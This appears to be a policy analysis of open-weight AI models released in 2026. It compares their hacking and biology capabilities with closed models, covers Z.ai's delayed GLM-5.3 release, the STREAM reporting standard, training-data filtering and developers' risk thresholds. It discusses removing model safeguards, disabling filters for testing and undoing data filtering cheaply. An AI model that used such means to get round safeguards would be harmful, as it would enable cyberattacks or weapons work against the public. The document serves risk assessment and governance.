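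Amazon has made the most explicit commitment of the companies that released open-weight models in late 2026. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, it promises not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds specified risk thresholds unless the model has appropriate safeguards. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and the automation of AI research. The promise is harder to keep for an open-weight model because users can remove the safeguards.

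Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, 2026. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) presents it as a model for software engineering and office tasks, and compares it with other models on coding and agent benchmarks. On a set of programming tasks that Amazon kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of the closed models GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%). In CAISI's tests, models that were better at harmless programming also tended to be better at building attacks. Ergo's coding scores are therefore a good reason to want hacking results for it, but they can't replace those results.

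Mistral Large 4 scored lower on the same tasks, at 39.4%, slightly below Opus 4.8. If its hacking skill is similarly modest, the missing hazard results would matter less for Large 4 than for Ergo. But coding scores are not a sure guide to hacking skill, and they don't measure biology capability.

### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It offered the model through its subscriptions and API but held back the weights. Axios reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the most sensitive hacking functions.

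The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). Z.ai had published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash a day earlier.

When the weights came out, Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai's international brand, again gave the reason for the delay. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (IT之家, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced hacking capabilities. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying model weights.

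Z.ai worked with outside experts before the delay began. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai published the total on launch day, so the search must have happened earlier.

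Reports disagree about how serious the flaws were. ChinaTechNews says more than 1,000 were of medium to high severity, while Axios says more than 1,000 were high or critical. The severity affects how much defenders gained, but either way the search gave the makers of the affected software a chance to fix flaws that attackers might later have found with the same model.

Two weeks is a short time for defenders to prepare. It lengthened GLM-5.3's lag of about four months on ExploitBench by roughly a tenth.

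It is unclear whether the delay made the model itself safer. Z.ai had said it would add safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security testing. A month after the weights came out, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, described the model as lacking "meaningful safeguards". KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. The model card gives no results from the extra evaluation and no comparison of the model before and after it.

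Before the evaluation was finished, Z.ai also announced how long the delay would last. A developer that sets a release date in advance can still postpone again if it finds something alarming, but it is under pressure to release on time. A rule stating which test results would block the release would give outsiders more to check.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their restrictions for as long as they like, but Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

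The licence retains one control, requiring any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to GLM-5.3 as a service. KIberblick points out that this clause is aimed at the largest cloud providers. It does not cover smaller hosts or people who run the model privately, which are more likely routes for misuse.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most people. The full weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes. The smallest compressed version needs 217 gigabytes and performs noticeably worse. Well-funded groups could still run the full model on their own or rented machines.

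### What Z.ai's hacking scores show

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports three hacking tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and prove they exist by triggering an error. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test exploit development. Z.ai used 869 tasks from ExploitGym and reported how many each model solved within two hours and within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
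|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, the result several news reports led with, but its lead of 0.7 percentage points over Fable 5 is too small to be meaningful. When a model attempts each of the 1,507 tasks once, chance alone typically moves its score by almost one point. An August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 83.3%, effectively tying with both.

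CyberGym also does little to separate these models. Fable 5's odds of success were about 1.5 times those of GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, but very roughly 11 times on ExploitBench. Someone who saw only the CyberGym scores would conclude that open-weight models had caught up at hacking. Z.ai's report is much more informative because it includes the other two tests, on which GLM-5.3 clearly lost. KrASIA reports that Z.ai also acknowledged that the model was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

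On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many tasks as GLM-5.3 at both time limits. GLM-5.3 is harder to compare with Kimi K3, because Z.ai adjusted each model's time for its normal generation speed, which it assumed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, Kimi K3 would need almost six hours of continuous writing to produce as much text as GLM-5.3 could in two. On that basis, it is fairer to compare Kimi K3's 70 tasks in six hours with GLM-5.3's 105 in two. That gap is smaller than the one at two hours each, when Kimi K3 solved 36.

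Giving models equal time is reasonable for some purposes, since a faster model is more useful to an attacker in a hurry. But it measures speed and skill together, and an attacker with more hardware could run several copies of a slow model at once.

The card gives less information about how the closed models were tested. The notes on CyberGym and ExploitBench describe only Z.ai's settings for GLM-5.3, so the other scores may come from outside sources that used different settings. On ExploitBench, Z.ai combined the best achievements from three rounds of testing. If the closed models had only one round, the true gap is larger than it looks.

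The identity of the closed model that scored 83.8% and 78.0% is also uncertain. The card lists it as "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while KrASIA lists it as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. "Fallback" probably means that another model answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request. In that case, the scores would partly reflect the substitute's answers, and the card would understate how far GLM-5.3 trails the underlying closed model.

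The card does not mention biology or chemistry. In it, Z.ai asks researchers to cite *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on an earlier model that came out in February, six months before GLM-5.3, so the report cannot contain test results for the newer model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the gains to later training, which concentrated on coding and long tasks. That training plausibly added little to the model's knowledge of biology, but the card provides no evidence either way.

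### Checking a document against STREAM

Problems like these are common enough that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have written a checklist for developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, which they developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies to chemistry and biology benchmarks, though they consider it relatively easy to extend to hacking.

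STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as separate criteria for human-graded and model-graded tests, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For each criterion, a report can earn no credit, partial credit for meeting a stated minimum, or full credit. The standard measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

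STREAM allows developers to leave out details that would aid misuse, but they should then show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. That way, readers don't have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

Judged by the main criteria, the reporting for two open-weight releases differs considerably. The GLM-5.3 card's reporting on its hacking tests is stronger than Meta's account of its weapons-related tests for Llama 4, as Ho and Berg describe it.

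| What STREAM asks for | GLM-5.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger each test is relevant to, and the result that would confirm it or rule it out | Names the skills; gives no such result | Names the types of weapon; gives no such result |
| An example question and answer | None | None |
| The number of questions and the scoring method | Gives both for all three tests | Gives neither |
| The model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the tools and prompts | Gives the software, settings and time limits; does not mention safeguards | Mentions red teaming only |
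| Scores, margins of error and the number of runs | Gives scores and runs; gives no margins of error | Gives none |
| A comparison with human experts, or a reason for using something else | Compares with other models; gives no reason for leaving out people | Gives none |
| A conclusion about risk, and what evidence would overturn it | Says the skill grew faster than expected; draws no conclusion about risk | Gives neither |

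Z.ai did best on the practical details of testing and worst on the criteria that connect a score to a decision. The tests are public, and another laboratory could try to reproduce its CyberGym score using the same software version and settings. The card describes how GLM-5.3 was tested on ExploitBench, where it scored 54.4%, but does not state whether that score, or a score of 80%, would be acceptable for a model that anyone can download.

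The omission of safeguards also matters because, if GLM-5.3 refused some tasks, its score understates its skill. Later testers found that it rarely refused such work, so the effect is probably small, but readers in August could not have known that.

### How closed developers' reports compare

Closed developers report more, but they also fall well short of STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of the time. Two analysts judged most of the tests separately. The three authors settled disagreements together, then invited each company to object. McCaslin and Righetti had helped to write STREAM, so the trial was not independent.

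| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for the best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These figures make the reports look better than they are, because they cover only the best-described test in each. OpenAI met only eight of 22 criteria for another of its biology tests. A report combining the best practices from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but none of the three met the other seven. No report included an example question, fully described how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or specified a result that would have overturned its conclusions.

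A score can mislead when a report doesn't explain how the test format affects it. In the o3 report, OpenAI said the model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later ran both models on the harder multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it used but not how that affected the comparison. An open-weight model that matched o3 on the easier format could be well behind it on the harder one.

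Comparisons with people can also help show how dangerous a model might be. Google DeepMind showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but this gave little sense of its danger. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that part of the comparison favours the model.

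Anthropic's report on Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a project. One redacted example would have helped without exposing the rest.

Some reporting on hacking was more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 system card described 58 hacking puzzles sorted by type, three simulated networks and 39 tasks from the public benchmark Cybench. Sorting the puzzles by type shows where a model is strong, which Z.ai's three totals do not.

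By 2026, the most detailed reports on closed models included evidence missing from all the open-weight documents in the first table. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those who used a model wrote better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario than those who had only the internet, scoring 0.64 against 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders found too many problems in even the best plans to consider them fully workable.

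Closed developers also publish results for less capable models. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) assessed Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, a fast closed model, for weapons-related, hacking and AI-research risks. Amazon therefore had a format for reporting on several hazard domains almost a year before it released Ergo.

A longer report does not necessarily make a stronger case that a model is safe. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers often publish results that look alarming without explaining why they indicate safety. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not say how it had reached that judgement or what result would have changed it.

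Ho and Berg found a similar problem in Anthropic's report, although they considered it the most thorough. For one trial, Anthropic said it would see significant additional risk if people with the model scored five times as high as people with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if scores could exceed 100%. The report did not give the range of possible scores. Anthropic had still stated a threshold for the test, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear thresholds for any of theirs.

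Ho and Berg also point out a limit on what any of these reports could show. A low score on a hard biology test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because someone making a weapon would still need physical skill, materials and a suitable laboratory. They concluded that the tests of 2025 neither provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out. They thought this uncertainty largely justified the extra precautions Anthropic took with Opus 4.

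### Reasons for saying little

One good reason for developers to withhold details about biology tests is that the questions and answers could help someone cause harm. Ho and Berg accept this in part, but doubt that it explains most of the omissions. The range of a score, the effort testers made and the qualifications of the people involved would do little to help an attacker. Developers also have an incentive to test lightly or report little, because an alarming result could delay a product.

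Time is another constraint. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams and outside evaluators working at once. A standard format could reduce that work because contributors wouldn't have to decide what to include each time.

Neither reason justifies reporting no results. A developer can publish its model's overall score on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench without revealing anything dangerous, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3. For biology, it could have a body such as SecureBio run private tests and publish only the totals. Cost is a more serious obstacle for a small company, particularly if the tests include human experts or a trial with volunteers.

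McCaslin and colleagues consider clear reporting especially important for open-weight models, because developers often cannot reverse a release. Any serious mistake in the report has to be found before the developer publishes the weights.

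## Why can hazardous skill run ahead of or behind general skill?

A model's skill at hazardous tasks depends partly on what its developer trained it on, so two models with equal general skill can differ widely on those tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis's general index. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

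Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the model can pick up hazardous skill at any of them. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Mid-training continues this with a smaller, more specialised collection. Post-training turns the model into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

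### Hacking skill from general training

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 far more post-training, with reinforcement learning on what the company describes as hundreds of kinds of task. As this training increased, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

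Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is plausible for the mid-training material, which came along with broad coding data, but less so for the reinforcement-learning tasks, because somebody had to build or choose them.

Exploit skill rose much more than ordinary coding skill from K3 to K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's in-house exploit test, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and a version of K3.1 Pro trained with all the security material solved 90.5%, multiplying the odds of success by 19. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, multiplying the odds by about 1.2. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference is very large. One likely reason is that small gains in reliability compound over the many steps of an exploit.

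### Z.ai's training on security tasks

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its new skill came from post-training. Z.ai trained it more deliberately on security, adding data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws.

Press accounts differ on how far Z.ai intended the result. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, while KrASIA reports that it was not a dedicated security model and that its hacking skill appeared as Z.ai expanded reinforcement learning on longer and more varied software tasks. Both can be right, because finding a flaw is a different skill from turning it into an attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws but did not intend its ExploitBench score to more than double.

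The scores in Z.ai's model card allow a rough check. The last column converts each gain to points on CAISI's scale, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of success.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% | 56 |
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding and computer tasks | 81.0% | 88.2% | 98 |
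| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | 149 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 227 |

Z.ai set out to improve GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws, but that ability improved no more than its performance on harmless computer work. Exploit development improved the most, but ordinary software engineering improved about two thirds as much. General training on long software tasks could therefore explain much of the model's gain in exploit development.

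One of Z.ai's training tasks shows how training on non-security work could also build the skills used in hacking. The model had to find out why a machine-learning program was running slowly, speed it up, and prove that the change had not damaged the output. Someone building an exploit works in a similar way, running a program, studying unexpected behaviour, changing something and checking the result. Z.ai would have had to train a second version without the security tasks to separate their effect from that of the other training, and it has published no such comparison.

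### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Claude?

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of hacking skill falling behind general skill. NVIDIA lists its scores as 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench score is level with those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's table. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 flaws, it produced no complete browser attacks.

The Decoder suggested that the contrast might be explained by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but little advanced hacking. A model trained mainly on those answers might match Claude on general benchmarks but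 still be poor at developing exploits.

The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. The Decoder cites as support that AISI and CAISI had to disable the American models' filters to measure their full hacking skill. This shows that the public, including anyone copying the public models, had little access to that skill. But the same gap would appear if American companies were ahead for any other reason. Outsiders cannot check the hypothesis because the joint assessment does not discuss distillation and the source of K3's training data is undisclosed.

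Several results suggest that K3's weakness had other causes. Open-weight models may trail on unfamiliar programming of any kind, as GLM-5.2 did on PortBench, CAISI's harmless test. That would explain why they trail on exploits, even without a shortage of hacking material. This evidence is indirect because CAISI has not published a PortBench score for K3.

K3 also did fairly well on long network attacks, which Anthropic's filters should also block. Irregular described K3 as following the path closed models had taken, and its lag of about five months on The Last Ones was typical for an open-weight model.

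K3 also did well on WMDP's biology questions, most of which a filter had blocked for Claude Sonnet 4.6. K3 could have learned those facts from ordinary documents, so even if its developer trained it on Claude's answers, the blocked topics would not necessarily leave a gap in its knowledge.

K3.1 Pro provides the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Moonshot removed security material from the model's training data, and it still solved 81.0% of the in-house exploit tasks, compared with K3's 33.3%. If a shortage of hacking examples had been K3's main limitation, further training without them should not have helped so much. Moonshot's filter may have missed some examples, though, so the result is not conclusive.

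GLM-5.2 provides evidence both for and against this hypothesis. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry thought the model might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In separate tests, Graphistry and another firm, Semgrep, found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. A model suspected of distillation can therefore be good at security work. But filters may let through requests for this kind of defensive work, and GLM-5.2 was poor at building exploits, as the hypothesis would predict. The distillation claim is also uncertain, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only 19 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which left little time to learn from it.

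### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skill

Moonshot removed security-related material from K3.1 Pro's mid-training data and reinforcement-learning tasks before publishing the weights, but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security-related material included.

The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must run code of its own choosing on the target. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model did this within three attempts. Constantin gives the results for all four models.

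| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% | 18 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal. Chance typically moves a score of 81% on 21 tasks by about nine percentage points, so one could not tell from Moonshot's figures whether the removal had any effect. Even with 42 tasks, chance could explain the difference. K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is far too large to be due to chance.

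Taken at face value, the drop in score is small in percentage points but larger by other measures. The removal took away 9.5 of the 57 percentage points that the fuller training had added, about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. On CAISI's scale, the drop was about 140 points, a little over a quarter of the gain.

None of these measures makes the released model weak at hacking. It solved 81.0% of Moonshot's tasks, more than twice as many as K3, and AISI later found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. But Moonshot's test is probably easier than ExploitBench, since K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench's target. The released model might therefore score lower on ExploitBench.

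The removal may have had little effect partly because it came late in training. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the model presumably kept what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a skill a base model already has is extremely hard to remove.

### Moonshot's release principle

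Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. The company says K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

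Maier takes the argument seriously but objects that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because Moonshot has not published its test. He also considers 81% high for a model that anyone can download. AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released more than four months earlier, which partly answers the first objection by supporting the claim that K3.1 Pro was behind the frontier. However, AISI tested network attacks, while Moonshot tested exploit development.

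A larger problem is that the "absolute frontier" includes closed models whose developers restrict who can use them for hacking. An open-weight release can stay behind that frontier and still give attackers far more help than they had before. The principle also sets no fixed limit, because the level of skill Moonshot could release under it rises each time closed models improve. OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models has the same weakness.

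Moonshot's comparison is still useful because developers seldom publish results both with and without a safety measure. Maier suggests asking other companies, open and closed, to publish the same comparison. A larger test, or one run by an outside institute, would show whether the removal worked.

### Filtering hazardous biology from training data

OpenAI says in its model card that it filtered some harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss still far exceeded OpenAI's expert baseline on one biology test. The filter may have lowered that score, but OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

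In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents used in a later stage. A milder version removed 4.96% of the later-stage documents, using a second program to decide which ones to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

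The filtered models knew much less of the biology that WMDP covers, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated skills. The effect of filtering was also harder to undo than that of safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times as many as the best of those safeguards withstood.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small. Even the unfiltered one got only about half of WMDP's four-option biology questions right, while Kimi K3, with about 400 times as many parameters, gets 89% right. The study is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a model near the frontier.

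Filtering can still be cheap to undo despite this greater resistance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing it in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the necessary expertise.

### Models that read DNA and proteins

Developers also filter the training data for specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests to measure how well this filtering worked.

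In tests, further training quickly restored some of the knowledge about viruses that had been excluded from Evo 2, though much less readily across more distantly related groups of viruses. Even without further training, Evo 2 contained information about the effects of mutations in human viruses, and this was about as useful for prediction as the information in a protein model whose training data included viruses. A model can apparently learn general biological patterns from permitted sequences and apply them to excluded ones.

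This did not make Evo 2 a practical tool for misuse. Its predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the research by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls this far too low for reliable malicious use.

Wei and colleagues had to compare Evo 2 with a different kind of model because no unfiltered version of Evo 2 existed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matching protein models on data with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

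Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest model and the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%. If large language models behave the same way, filtering could matter more for a model like Kimi K3 than for the small models in *Deep Ignorance*.

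However, further training restored almost all the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but no more than about $80 in computing time even for the largest. Filtering therefore makes a biological model less capable when people first download it, but does little to stop someone with the right data and skills.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data works best when a hazardous skill comes from a small, recognisable set of documents that little else depends on. Specialised facts about dangerous pathogens come fairly close to meeting these conditions. More than 90% of the documents screened in *Deep Ignorance* contained too few suspicious terms to need further checking, and a model can write letters, solve equations or fix software without the documents that the filter removed.

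Hacking depends much more on ordinary skills. To build an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, understand how a program uses memory, run experiments and correct its own mistakes. A good coding assistant needs the same skills. Someone reading a bug report can learn from it both how to repair the program and how to attack it.

*DETER* (2026) notes that the data left after filtering still teach some of the unwanted skill, and that filtering more heavily also removes more of the wanted skills. It proposes keeping the data and repeatedly suppressing the unwanted skill during pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* instead removes individual tokens. This can be more selective than deleting whole documents, which can throw away a lot of good material because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Token filtering is unlikely to help much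 when the same passage teaches both programming and hacking.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a model that practised long debugging tasks would get better at many of the steps an attack requires even if the developer had removed every document about attacks. Moonshot could remove the security tasks from K3.1 Pro's training, but removing the debugging tasks as well would make the model worse at the work its customers want.

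The contrast with biology is only partial, because biological misuse takes more than rare facts. Diagnosing a failed experiment draws on general laboratory knowledge that also appears in textbooks and research papers, and a filter strict enough to remove it would make the model less useful to scientists. Filtering may therefore lower scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used, much more than it reduces a model's ability to help in a laboratory.

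The experiments were also very different. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for small models from the start of training, while Moonshot apparently filtered only the later training data for a very large one. A fairer test of filtering for hacking would train two coding models from scratch, one without security material, and compare their scores on exploits and ordinary programming. If the filtered model lost most of its exploit skill but kept its programming skill, hacking would be easier to filter out than Moonshot's result suggests.

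## Have open models reached the level at which closed developers add safeguards?

In hacking, open-weight models have matched the first closed model that OpenAI treated as "High". On some tests, they have also matched models whose release Anthropic restricted. None has matched GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its higher "Critical" level in September 2026. In biology, the leading open-weight models have probably passed the closed models that first received extra safeguards in mid-2025, but the evidence is indirect.

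### Why the lag does not settle the question

Suppose a developer adds safeguards once its models can do a certain dangerous task, and its first model that can do so appears in February. Open-weight models would be able to do the task in June if they lag by four months, or in September if they lag by seven. Anyone could then download a model that does the task, even if closed models had pulled much further ahead.

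The security researcher Saxe applies this reasoning to cybercrime in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents able to help with many tasks could transform it. If so, an open-weight model of moderate skill could matter more to criminals than a stronger closed model they can't use.

A small gap between open and closed models doesn't prove that the open models are dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology or hacking. By that judgement, an open-weight model that had caught up with them could not have posed those risks either.

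### What the thresholds say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of hazardous skill in each field.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic relevant technical background, enabling them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
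| Cyber | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model it rates High, and during development for one it rates Critical. It also requires security controls at both levels. Such controls are largely meant to stop outsiders from getting the weights, so a developer that followed these rules could hardly publish them for a High model.

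For biology and chemistry, "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021, so open-weight models released since then don't count toward the baseline, however much they already help novices.

These definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it applied the same definition of Critical to Astra in September.

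The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic has a lower threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. The lower threshold grew out of a 2024 threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create or deploy such weapons. The higher one began in March 2025 as a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to match the intended threat more closely.

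Anthropic appears to have no equivalent written threshold for hacking. The policy changes it logged up to May 2026 set thresholds for weapons and AI research, but not for hacking. The nearest equivalent is its decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

| Level | First closed model its developer treated as reaching it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 |
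| OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 |
| OpenAI's High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| Anthropic's restricted release over hacking | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical, cyber | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |

Developers added safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without firm evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. An open-weight model that equals one of these has reached the skill level at which a developer became unsure whether the threshold had been crossed, which may be some way below the threshold.

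OpenAI's decisions on Astra show the difference between suspecting that a model has reached the Critical level and finding that it has. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and the company paused some internal work with the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra met the definition of Critical. By then, OpenAI had more test results, and experts had watched the model attack well-protected software.

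The definitions are also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the biology definition could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and calls the High threshold for hacking vague. Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on a model's scores but disagree on whether it meets the High threshold.

### Matching open models on hacking

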